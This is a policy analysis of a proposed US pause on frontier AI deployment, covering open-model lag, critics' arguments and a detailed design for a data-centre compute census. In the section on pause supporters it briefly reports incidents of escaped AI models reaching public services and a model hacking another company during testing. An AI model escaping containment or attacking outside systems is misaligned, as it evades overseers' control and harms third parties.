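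The gap in cybersecurity is wider. In October, Epoch AI put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, slightly older open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

The table shows how a pause would change open models' lag behind closed models, which is three months in general ability and six and a half months in cybersecurity. It assumes the closed developers release a new flagship the day the pause begins, then nothing anywhere until it ends. At full speed, open models make a month of ordinary progress each month. At half speed they make half a month's progress, which might happen if they depend on learning from new closed models. "Ahead" means ahead of the best closed model the public can use.

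| Gap and speed of open models | At the start | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, full speed | 3 months behind | Level | 3 months ahead | 9 months ahead |
| General, half speed | 3 months behind | 1.5 months behind | Level | 3 months ahead |
| Cybersecurity, full speed | 6.5 months behind | 3.5 months behind | 0.5 months behind | 5.5 months ahead |
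| Cybersecurity, half speed | 6.5 months behind | 5 months behind | 3.5 months behind | 0.5 months behind |

Full speed is probably a more accurate assumption than a slowdown. The usual reason to expect a slowdown is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that distillation from American models made at most a relatively small contribution to Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

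Open models may even be improving faster than closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports on an analysis by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, which campaigns for open models. Mozilla measured how long a task models can complete and found that open models were 4.4 months behind, but that their abilities were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 for closed models. If those rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months without a pause and in about three with one. Small errors in the doubling times would change the eleven-month estimate a lot, but the three-month estimate less.

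The table covers only models the public can use. Closed developers would keep training during the pause, and if they trained at their normal speed, they could restore the original gap as soon as officials approved their new models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier with private models. A deployment pause therefore threatens the public lead much more than the private one, unless lost revenue forces developers to train less.

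Open developers might also stop publishing weights once they were ahead, because publishing them would give away the best model on the market. @IT reports that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, one of the November releases, is available only through the company's own service.

Few people can run the largest open models on their own machines. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. Most users would have to rent access from a cloud company. A pause that counts any outside access as deployment would forbid American cloud companies from offering new open models above the threshold. Law-abiding Americans would then lose access to new open models as well as closed ones, while foreign users and criminals would not.

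This matters most for security. Defenders can now use closed models to find and repair flaws six or seven months before attackers get similar abilities from an open model. After a six-month pause, that head start could be down to two weeks. In early December, American security agencies and eight large technology companies issued statements on recent advances in cryptography and urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The blogger thezvi warned in *AI #197* that new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. Letting named defenders use the newest models during the pause would preserve most of their head start, making this the pause's most valuable exemption.

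### The critics' case

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, responded to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a proposed pause on models. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative, and that safety research can proceed alongside more capable systems. He also argued that China would not stop, so the United States would lose its advantage and the danger would remain. The argument about China is hard to answer because it applies even if AI is very dangerous. The more certain it is that others will build a dangerous model, the less a country gains by holding back its own. But the bill would stop training as well as deployment. Under a pause on deployment alone, American developers would keep most of their technical lead, and the country would mainly lose sales and influence.

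R Street, a free-market think tank, is best known in this debate for senior fellow Adam Thierer's remark that Sanders's data-centre construction bill might as well be called the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act", quoted in Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers*. In *Adam Thierer Testimony* (Thierer, 2025), he told a House hearing that excessive regulation would undercut American efforts to stay ahead of China, but he was discussing state and European rules, not a pause on models.

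Some evidence supports applying Thierer's argument to models. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, April 2026) argues that American companies want the most capable systems regardless of cost, while China wants the widest reach and offers free models that are good enough for many uses. A deployment pause would barely affect the American competition over capability but would help China gain users, because customers who adopted a Chinese model during the pause might not come back. Thierer's warning is therefore a stronger argument against a deployment pause if "the lead" means customers than if it means ability.

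Brookings, another think tank, addresses only construction freezes. Its *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a freeze may quiet local opposition for a while but works only if officials use the time to gather data, improve transparency and bring companies, legislators and residents together. Estimates of data centres' effects vary greatly because analysts can't see the companies' figures. The same criticism would apply to a deployment pause during which officials learned nothing. It also supports the compute census, which would give officials figures that outsiders can't get.

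The Center for Data Innovation also criticized the construction bill. In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, Omaar (2026) wrote that a policy driven by real concern about AI safety would focus on evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and requiring transparency. A deployment pause acts on models, so it avoids the complaint that the remedy is unrelated to the danger. But a government can require everything on Omaar's list without stopping any releases, so supporters of a pause have to show that the rules would otherwise come too late.

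### The replies

The events of June are good evidence that rules written while companies race come late. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, observes that the government was apparently caught by surprise over Fable 5 and had to improvise with powers not designed for AI. But Bullock argues that an agency cannot build the expertise for complex regulation "in a matter of days or even months". If that is right, a short pause would not produce a capable regulator, and Congress should start building one now whether or not it wants a pause.

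Supporters of a pause cite the summer's incidents as examples of the harm caused by not waiting. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's escaped models got into Hugging Face and four other publicly available services, and that one of Meta's models hacked another company after a mistake in a test's settings. These incidents weaken ITIF's claim that the risks are speculative, but they are poor evidence for delaying releases in particular, because all of them happened during testing. A coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute cited the incidents in a letter to Senate leaders, which asked for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits but did not ask for a pause (ARI, 2026).

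The hope that other countries might join has the least support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused the call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times described the call as an attempt to curb Chinese development. Many campaigners for a halt never wanted the United States to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that even Pause AI, a group at the far end of the movement, mainly asks for a pause under an international treaty that China would also sign. The same essay estimates that concrete safety rules would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, but that estimate doesn't cover months without a release.

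The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Negotiators would be unlikely to finish one within a six-month pause, so a government should estimate the costs assuming no other country joins.

### What developers say about pausing together

The heads of the leading American companies have endorsed slowing down together, which is a weaker commitment than promising to stop if others do. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises Amodei's September plan in three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators continuing access to its work. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked development. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek cooperation with authoritarian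 states where feasible. Amodei acknowledged that verifying whether those states kept their promises would be difficult.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Neither specified which work his company would stop or which rivals would have to stop first.

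In November, Amodei came closer to accepting compulsion. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". That would justify blocking a model that had shown a problem, but not blocking every new model for six months. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that Anthropic's example will slow anyone, because the company is itself racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race.

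Financial pressure makes it harder for any company to pause first. Anthropic has filed a confidential draft for a stock market listing, and xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its work, Outlook India reports. A legal pause would stop all the American developers on the same day, so none would lose ground to another by waiting, but it would not stop their Chinese competitors.

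## What the compute census must record

A deployment pause costs money every month, so officials should spend it collecting only figures they will use. Their review will need answers to four questions:

- Who could train a frontier model?
- Who could run one at scale?
- Where would officials serve an order to stop?
- What has changed since the last count?

About a dozen fields are enough to answer the census's questions. By comparison, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, sent more than 400 data-centre projects a survey with over 250 questions this autumn, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). Texas had paused approvals of new grid connections for large data centres, but this did not affect the release of AI models.

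Suppose a frontier training run takes 10²⁶ operations and officials want to know who could finish one in 180 days. At 40 per cent of its maximum speed, an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 6.2 × 10²¹ in 180 days. A developer would therefore need about 16,100 H100-equivalents working together. The largest training runs are probably well above 10²⁶ operations by now, and would need proportionally more chips to finish in the same time.

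### Essential fields

Officials need the exact address of each site, because somebody may have to go there with an order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires only a code that identifies the municipality. Operators seem willing to tell a regulator things they won't tell the public. In Texas, 95 per cent of the projects in the audit answered the survey, but by 3 December only six had agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thinks its plan to publish GPS coordinates deterred some of them, and now asks to publish only the county. The census could likewise collect the address but publish only the county.

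The form also has to define a site. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) ran a pilot survey of data centres this year. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) defined a facility as a dedicated building or a marked-off part of one. Its proposed national survey would also cover a campus whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The EU wants a separate return for each data centre on a campus, while S. 4214, Sanders's construction bill, treats adjoining sites under common control as one. Four neighbouring halls could therefore count as one site or four. Either rule would work for the census, as long as the form records which halls share a network.

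The census form should ask for the type of data centre, the legal names of its owner and operator, and a contact who can halt a job at any hour. In a rented centre, a landlord may control the power, a cloud company the machines and a tenant the software. The EU's rules distinguish these arrangements well. In a "colocation" centre, customers install and manage their own servers, so an order to stop a training run should go to the customer. The landlord could stop the run only by cutting off power or the network. In a "co-hosting" centre, the operator supplies the servers and could presumably suspend the customer's account.

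The census should also name the main tenants, for instance anyone who controls at least 1,000 H100-equivalents. S. 5616, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, would have required chip sellers and cloud providers to collect information from foreign customers, including their names, internet addresses and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own a company). The census needs the names and beneficial owners of domestic tenants too, because a developer could otherwise hide its size by renting through several subsidiaries. Companies will probably object. Ed Hirs, an energy fellow at the University of Houston, called the Texas survey "very, very intrusive" and expected developers to dislike its questions about finances and ownership. The census can omit the questions about finances.

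Operators should list chips by model and number instead of reporting a site's total computing power. An H100's rated speed doubles from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, and doubles again if the company counts sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. Two companies with identical clusters of 30,000 H100s could therefore honestly report 3 × 10¹⁹ and 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, in the Federal Register (2024), excluded sparsity but, like the 2023 order, didn't specify a number format. With chip models and counts, officials can calculate computing power the same way for every operator, and recalculate it if they change the measure. The instructions should define one packaged processor as one chip, because Nvidia's Blackwell generation puts two pieces of silicon in each package.

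The speed of the network between chips is the best guide to whether they could train a model together. Suppose two halls each train a copy of a model with a trillion parameters and exchange corrections of two bytes per parameter after every step. Each exchange is 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If the calculation for each step takes 10 seconds, the chips spend 94 per cent of their time waiting. Inference needs much less communication with the outside, since an answer of 1,000 tokens is a few kilobytes. The form should therefore include the network speed within each group of chips, between groups, and from the site to the outside.

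The two halls could still train a model together over a slow link. If they exchanged corrections once every 100 steps, they would wait 160 seconds in every 1,160, or 14 per cent of the time, although the model might learn less from each step. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances of this kind to let many data centres act as one. This is one reason they would rather track chips than search for secret data centres.

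The census must also record whether each chip is running, installed but idle, stored, or on order. An idle chip can join a training run tomorrow, so it belongs in the total of installed compute. A stored chip still needs a rack, cables and power, and a chip on order may be months away. Listing stored and ordered chips separately shows officials how much capacity is coming without inflating the present total.

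Finally, every return needs the same reference date. The EU asks for the servers and storage installed on 31 December, but if a site's installed power demand changed during the year, the operator reports a weighted average of that demand. A centre that grew from 10 megawatts to 30 on 1 October would report 15, half its year-end demand. An average may be reasonable in a study of energy efficiency, but officials reviewing AI models need to know what is installed now.

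### Useful fields and fields to leave out

The power supplied to a site limits how many chips it can run, and the power drawn gives a rough idea of how many it is running. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 20,000 H100s need 28 megawatts. If the site never draws more than 14 megawatts, many of the chips are idle or somewhere else. Peak and average power draw are enough for this check. In March, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked the EIA to collect hourly figures as well (U.S. Senate, 2026). Grid planners need those, but a reviewer of AI models mostly doesn't. The senators also asked for the energy used by AI servers to be reported separately from general cloud computing. That would help more, because it would distinguish AI sites from ordinary ones.

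Operators could also estimate how much of their computing went to training, inference and other work in the past quarter. The estimate would show officials what a shutdown would interrupt, but it would be a poor guide to capacity, since a developer can switch many of the same chips from inference to training. It is also hard to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to tell training from inference, and for inspectors with continuing physical access in the meantime, which would give much stronger evidence than an operator's estimate. The proposal would require monitoring of any concentration above 16 H100-equivalents.

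A register of chip use would be more reliable. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". A data centre's operator logs what its chips did, lets a verifier check the log, and shows that too few hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of maximum speed. A cluster of 18,000 H100s provides 38.9 million H100-hours in a 90-day quarter. If the verifier confirmed 36 million of them, the other 2.9 million would cover only about 4 per cent of the run. A developer could still hide the run by spreading it over about two dozen such clusters, so officials would have to add up the unexplained hours at every site.

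Checking a register is difficult. One method is to rerun some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also doubt that power use alone would reveal what a well-resourced state was computing. An alternative is to restrict the network so that, for example, 128 chips can communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still answer users, but combining them with others for a large training run would be inefficient. Scher and Thiergart had rival governments in mind, and a company would probably find it harder to cheat its own government. Even so, a first census should not demand complete registers from everyone. It could require operators of large clusters to keep their logs for a year in case officials ask for them. The EU already makes operators keep records of their measuring points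 and devices for at least ten years.

Security matters to the review because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model outside any pause. But a detailed list of locks, guards and software weaknesses at every large site would help that thief. The form should record only whether an independent auditor has checked the site's physical and digital security, and when.

Memory affects who could run an AI model at scale, but the census doesn't need a separate question about it because officials can look it up once they know the exact chip model. The H200, for example, does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Officials should not estimate inference capacity from H100-equivalents alone. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has only about 15 per cent of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic but has faster memory. A chip has to read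 an AI model's weights from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer, so 10,000 H20s can do far more of some inference work than 1,500 H100s, even though the conversion treats them as equal.

The census can omit water, noise, wages and emissions. These matter to a data centre's neighbours, but none of the four questions depends on them, and every added question takes staff time. EIA expects its proposed national survey to take about 8.7 hours per response, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Commerce estimated that its 2024 rule would take a total of 5,000 hours a year and cover at most 15 companies at first, which averages at least 333 hours per company. Much of that time would presumably have gone on questions about models. An operator with a good equipment inventory could probably complete the compute census in a few days.

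### What four other lists ask

Under the U.S. Senate text of S. 4214, the Energy Secretary would report every quarter on each AI data centre. The report would cover the centre's financial vehicles, water, energy, greenhouse gases, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, wages, jobs, and agreements on land and utilities. It would also include a certification that the centre had used no government subsidies.

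The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal covered the leading AI developers and cloud providers, according to *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A company would notify BIS that it had, or planned, a training run or cluster above the threshold, and then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions.

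EIA launched a voluntary pilot survey in March, having identified 196 companies and planning to ask each about at least one data centre (EIA, 2026). The survey covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, server metrics and cooling. It opened with questions about backup power and its fuels, Kearney reported for Reuters. To save companies time, EIA gave each respondent only some of the questions. The EU's rules require yearly reports on energy, water, heat, equipment and data traffic.

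| Field | S. 4214 | Commerce, 2024 | EIA pilot, 2026 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Each AI data centre | Location | Region, age, floor area | Municipality, floor area |
| Owner and operator | Financial vehicles | Company that reports | Operating company | Both, with contacts |
| Main tenants | No | No | No | No names |
| Chips by model and number | No | Total computing power | "Server metrics" | Server performance score |
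| Memory | No | No | Not listed | Data storage only |
| Networking | No | Links above 300 Gbit/s | Not listed | Outside traffic only |
| Power | Energy use and infrastructure needs | No | Yearly use, on-site generation | Installed demand, yearly use |
| Status | No | Clusters planned in next six months | Not listed | No |
| Training, inference, other | No | Training plans | Not listed | No |
| Security | No | Protection of training and weights | Not listed | No |
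| Date | Quarterly | Quarterly | Yearly figures | Yearly; equipment at 31 December |

Only the Commerce list could help much in identifying who could train a frontier model, because it would show which companies have large, tightly linked clusters. But the topics that the rule lists for BIS's questions all concern models: training plans, weights, safety tests and other risks. The location and computing power of each cluster appear only in the explanatory text's description of what Biden's order required. BIS could still have asked about them, because the rule's list of topics was not exhaustive.

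The rule also had a gap that would be serious in a census. A company had to notify BIS if it was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster, so a firm that already had one and didn't plan to add another could argue that it had nothing to report. The explanatory text suggests that BIS wanted such firms to report, and the 2023 order plainly covered anyone who possessed a cluster. A census rule should use the word "possess" so that it clearly covers existing clusters.

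No list shows who could run a frontier model at scale. The Commerce proposal would miss a company with many small, separate groups of chips, which could be enough for inference. The EU's server score reveals little about a server's AI chips, because operators can look it up by the part number of the central processor. A sustainability label that the EU proposed this year would not help either. Engadget's *The EU will force data centers to disclose their energy and water use* describes a scheme about energy and water, and Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticizes the draft for not addressing the efficiency of the computing equipment.

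The EU's list is the best of the four for serving an order because it gives contacts for both the owner and the operator. It is weaker on tenants because a colocation operator may collect its customers' figures anonymously, so officials could not total one developer's holdings across sites. EIA knows which companies it surveys, but other agencies may be unable to use that information. Voltgrid News reports that the proposed national survey would publish only totals, under a 2018 confidentiality law. That law also generally bars the government from using a company's answers to regulate it unless the company consents.

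All four lists could show some change over time, though mostly in energy use. Commerce's quarterly notices would also have given up to six months' warning of new clusters.

S. 4214 would require the least information about computing, but it would give the Energy Secretary strong powers, including subpoenas, written questions and inspections. The Secretary could use them to enforce the freeze as well as to compile the reports. The bill would forbid upgrades to existing centres, and an upgrade is difficult to prove without knowing which chips were there before. The Secretary could therefore argue that the bill already allows officials to demand a list of chips.

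### A return from a rented site

In this invented example, Larch Property owns a building that Alder Cloud operates. Alder owns the chips and rents them to Kestrel, an AI developer; Fenwick, a drug company; and Orrin, which runs a chatbot. The site has H100s and newer N2 chips, each of which counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Site | Number 04417, with exact address |
| Date of count | 1 March 2027 |
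| Type | Co-hosting |
| Owner | Larch Property |
| Operator | Alder Cloud, with a 24-hour contact |
| Network within groups | Group A: 400 Gbit/s per chip; group B: 800 Gbit/s per chip |
| Network between A and B | 100 Gbit/s in total |
| Network to outside | 100 Gbit/s in total |
| Power | 45 MW supplied; 30 MW peak draw; 27 MW average |
| Security | Independent audit, November 2026 |

Alder then lists its chips in lots, each with one model, status, group and tenant.

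| Lot | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status | Group | Tenant | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 H100 | 12,000 | Running | A | Kestrel | 70% training, 30% inference |
| 2 | 3,000 H100 | 3,000 | Running | A | Fenwick | Drug simulation |
| 3 | 3,000 H100 | 3,000 | Idle | A | Fenwick | None |
| 4 | 2,000 N2 | 5,000 | Running | B | Kestrel | Inference |
| 5 | 2,000 N2 | 5,000 | Running | B | Orrin | Inference |
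| 6 | 1,000 N2 | 2,500 | Stored | None | Reserved for Orrin | None |
| 7 | 4,000 N2 | 10,000 | On order | None | Reserved for Orrin | None |

The site has 28,000 H100-equivalents of installed compute. Kestrel's 12,000 H100s in group A would need 241 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, so under current contracts no tenant could finish such a run within 180 days using a single group. Alder could finish one in 161 days if it took back all of group A.

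Several tenants could run a large model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte at 8 bits per parameter, so one copy fits in the memory of 16 H100s. Kestrel's H100s alone could run about 750 copies. An order to stop Kestrel's training should go to Alder, which can suspend the account, with a copy to Kestrel. Officials should expect the next count to show that Orrin's installed compute has risen from 5,000 H100-equivalents to 17,500.

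### Leaving out networking, tenants or status

The census needs a networking field because the slow link between Kestrel's two groups would lengthen the run. If Kestrel exchanged corrections once every 100 steps, as in the earlier example, the run would take about 197 days. If it exchanged them after every step, it would finish sooner without group B. Officials who didn't know about the slow link would add the two groups together, get 17,000 H100-equivalents, and estimate that the run would take only 170 days.

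If the census did not record tenants, all 18,000 H100s in group A would appear to be Alder's. Officials would conclude that Alder, a cloud company, could train a frontier model in 161 days, and they might never hear of Kestrel, the only company at the site that is training models. They could also underestimate how much compute Kestrel has. If Kestrel rented 10,000 H100-equivalents from each of four other operators, each site would look too small to matter, although together they would let Kestrel serve a great many users.

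If the census left out status, the site would seem to have 9,000 N2s instead of 4,000. Orrin would appear to control 17,500 H100-equivalents, more than the yardstick, when it has 5,000 in operation. Counting only the chips that were running on 1 March would cause the opposite error. The census would show only 15,000 H100s in Group A, too few for the 180-day run, although Fenwick could switch on the other 3,000 the next morning.

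### Counting each chip once

Larch, Alder and the three tenants could each believe that the census covers them. Larch would report the 28,000 H100-equivalents in its building, Alder would report the same chips because it owns and runs them, and the tenants would together report them a third time. The national total would then include 84,000 H100-equivalents for a site that has 28,000. Commerce's 2024 wording risked similar double counting, because one company can acquire a cluster and another can come into possession of it.

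The simplest remedy is to make whoever manages the machines count them. At this site that is Alder. In a colocation centre it would be the customer, who installs and manages the servers. The building's owner would name the operator and report the power supply, but would not report any chips. Tenants would list what they rent, and officials would use those lists to check the operator's return without adding them to the total. Officials could then publish one total of chips and a separate breakdown by the tenants who control them.

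The census works only if everyone identifies each site the same way. Larch might call a building "Plains Campus" while Alder calls it "Central 3", so the agency should issue one number for each site and require every party to use it. Kestrel would report lots 1 and 4 at site 04417. If Kestrel sublet 2,000 of its H100s to another developer, both would cite lot 1, and officials could reassign those chips to the other developer without changing the national total.

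The census needs an identifier for each chip because chips can move between sites. Manufacturers give their processors or circuit boards serial numbers, which operators can usually export from their inventory software. If 1,000 chips move from one operator's site to another's around the date of the count, both operators may report them, and the matching serial numbers would reveal the duplicates. Operators may not want to hand over a complete list, since serial numbers could reveal where they bought their chips. They could instead all use the same secret formula to scramble the numbers, so that the same chip would always produce the same code but outsiders could not read its serial number.

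Recording serial numbers also makes it possible to detect changes that don't affect the total. Suppose Alder reports 18,000 H100s in both March and September, but 2,000 of the March serial numbers are missing in September and 2,000 new ones have replaced them. Alder may have replaced faulty chips under warranty, or it may have sold working ones to a buyer who has not filed a return. On the September form, Alder should therefore have to state what happened to each missing chip and name the buyer of any it sold.

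## Deciding who must report and collecting the returns

The law has to specify which operators fill in the form. S. 5616 and Commerce's 2024 proposal set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second. S. 4214 uses 20 megawatts, and New York's freeze on data-centre permits uses 50. Under any of these thresholds, the same site could be covered or exempt, depending on details that the drafters left out.

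### Thresholds in operations per second

The 10²⁰ threshold takes about 101,000 H100s to reach at the chip's 16-bit rating of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second without sparsity. It takes 51,000 at 8 bits, and 25,000 at Nvidia's highest advertised figure, which adds sparsity. A company with 60,000 H100s is therefore exempt at the 16-bit rate but covered at the other two.

The wording of S. 5616 favours the smallest chip count. The U.S. Senate text covers a data centre if its "theoretical maximum" capacity is 10²⁰ "integer or floating-point operations per second". The most natural reading of a chip's theoretical maximum is its fastest advertised rate, and the mention of integers suggests that low-precision arithmetic counts. An operator would object that sparsity does not speed up its training runs. Commerce's proposal excluded sparsity, so the dispute there would be only between 51,000 and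 101,000 chips.

Newer chips widen the range because they can also do 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product that data centres have been installing since 2025, performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ dense operations per second per chip at 16 bits, 5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits and 10¹⁶ at 4 bits. Sparsity doubles the 4-bit figure. Reaching the same threshold therefore takes 40,000, 20,000, 10,000 or 5,000 chips, depending on which figure is used. Nvidia advertises its newer Rubin chip at 5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second, so 2,000 of those would be enough. Officials wrote the threshold in 2023 for a handful of giant clusters, and without any amendment it could now cover a single data-centre hall.

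S. 5616 is also unclear about which machines count. Its definition ends with the words "for training covered frontier artificial intelligence models", so a company that only runs finished models could argue that it does not have to report. The duty to report falls on whoever "owns" the data centre, which might mean the landlord if the site is rented.

### Thresholds in megawatts

A power threshold depends on how much electricity each chip needs. Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight chips and draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Adding 10 per cent for cooling and electrical losses gives the 1.4 kilowatts used earlier. In an older building with 30 per cent overhead, each chip needs 1.66 kilowatts, and 20 megawatts runs 12,000 H100s instead of 14,000. Network switches add a little more, but servers rarely draw their maximum. The 1.4-kilowatt estimate is probably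 right to within a fifth, a much smaller error than the factor of four in the H100's rated speed.

A rack of 72 GB200 chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip with cooling. At that rate, 20 megawatts can power 10,000 chips, which together have as much computing power as 25,000 H100s.

Other reporting thresholds vary, with some higher and some lower. A House bill, H.R. 9183, would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental effects every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The national survey that EIA proposed in November would start at 1 megawatt, and the EU's reporting scheme starts at 500 kilowatts, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The table converts each threshold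 into a number of chips.

| Threshold | Used in | H100s | GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s, dense 16-bit | S. 5616 and Commerce, on one reading | 101,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s, dense 8-bit | S. 5616 and Commerce, on another | 51,000 | 20,000 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s, fastest advertised rate | S. 5616, read literally | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| 50 MW | New York; H.R. 9183 | 36,000 | 25,000 |
| 20 MW | S. 4214 | 14,000 | 10,000 |
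| 1 MW of computing equipment | EIA's proposed survey | 780 | 560 |
| 500 kW of computing equipment | EU | 390 | 280 |

Megawatt figures are ambiguous too. New York counts the power a data centre can use, H.R. 9183 counts either peak load or rated capacity, and the EU and EIA count only power for computing equipment, not cooling. If an operator has built a site for 60 megawatts but draws 15 while it fills the halls, New York's rule and H.R. 9183 would cover it, but a rule based on current load would miss it until the operator had installed most of its chips. A site's power use also doesn't show what kind of computers it has, so a 20-megawatt site may contain no AI chips.

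### A threshold that fits the census

The 10²⁰ threshold is too high for this census if officials use the dense 16-bit rate. It would exempt a site with 100,000 H100s, about six times the 16,100 needed for a 180-day training run. S. 4214's 20-megawatt threshold would cover a site with 16,100 H100s, which would need 22.5 megawatts. It would not cover a site with 6,440 GB200s, which can do the same work on 13 megawatts.

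A better rule would cover any site with at least 5,000 H100-equivalents and any company that controls at least 16,000 in total. Such a company would list every site where it has at least 1,000. Without the company-wide test, a developer could stay out of the census by spreading its chips among sites with 4,900 each.

The rule must specify:

- the arithmetic: dense 16-bit operations at the manufacturer's published rate;
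- the chips: everything installed, including idle ones;
- the site: all halls on one campus under common control;
- the date of the count.

Operators shouldn't have to convert their chip counts to H100-equivalents themselves. The agency can publish a list of each chip model's value in H100-equivalents and update it when a new chip goes on sale.

Power is still useful for deciding who must reply. Every data centre with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment could file either a full return or a one-line declaration that it is below the threshold. Officials could then distinguish a small site from one that had ignored them. Voltgrid News reports that EIA expects about 1,400 respondents at that size. Most of them would need to file only the declaration. At present, 5,000 H100-equivalents require about 7 megawatts using H100s or 4 using GB200s, which leaves some room for chips to become more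 efficient before a covered site could fall below 1 megawatt.

### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

In January 2024, EIA tried to collect monthly electricity figures from 82 cryptocurrency-mining companies. It estimated in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2024) that the companies would need 492 hours to complete 984 returns, or half an hour per return. Few compulsory surveys require less work, but this one lasted only 37 days.

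Federal agencies normally consult the public before sending out a form. On 24 January, EIA asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that clears such forms, for emergency permission to skip that step, and received it two days later. According to Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024), EIA made the request because a rising Bitcoin price might encourage more mining while a cold snap was straining the grid. The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry association, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued on 22 February, the day before the first returns were due. They argued that no emergency existed because miners are among the first customers to switch off in a cold snap.

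A judge blocked the survey the next day. OMB withdrew its approval three days after that, and in a settlement on 1 March EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received. To try again, EIA would have to publish a new proposal and take comments for 60 days, according to NCLA (2024), the civil liberties group that represented the miners.

The miners complained about more than the timetable. Lee Bratcher, the council's president, objected to the government "demanding—and promising to publish—sensitive business information" under threat of criminal penalties, as quoted in Disruption Banking's *The U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration Agree to Discontinue* (2024). But the lawsuit depended on EIA's failure to consult, which the agency could have avoided by starting three or four months earlier. The case didn't establish that a federal agency lacks the power to ask such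 questions.

### EIA's second attempt

EIA was much more careful this year. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Reuters (*US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*) that the pilot surveys were "a data exploration exercise" that would lead to a permanent survey. The first three covered Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. Abbey explained in an April letter to Senator Warren that the 196 companies could refuse to answer because EIA was using a general clearance for testing questionnaires, which allows only voluntary questions. He planned pilots in at least three more states by 30 September, followed by a mandatory survey.

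Senator Elizabeth Warren's office declared victory too early in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). EIA published its proposal for the national survey on 27 November, but Voltgrid News found nothing in it about whether companies would have to reply, and no published results from the pilots. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and EIA intends to run the survey later that year. Officials will therefore have spent at least nine months on pilots and consultation before they can send the first national form.

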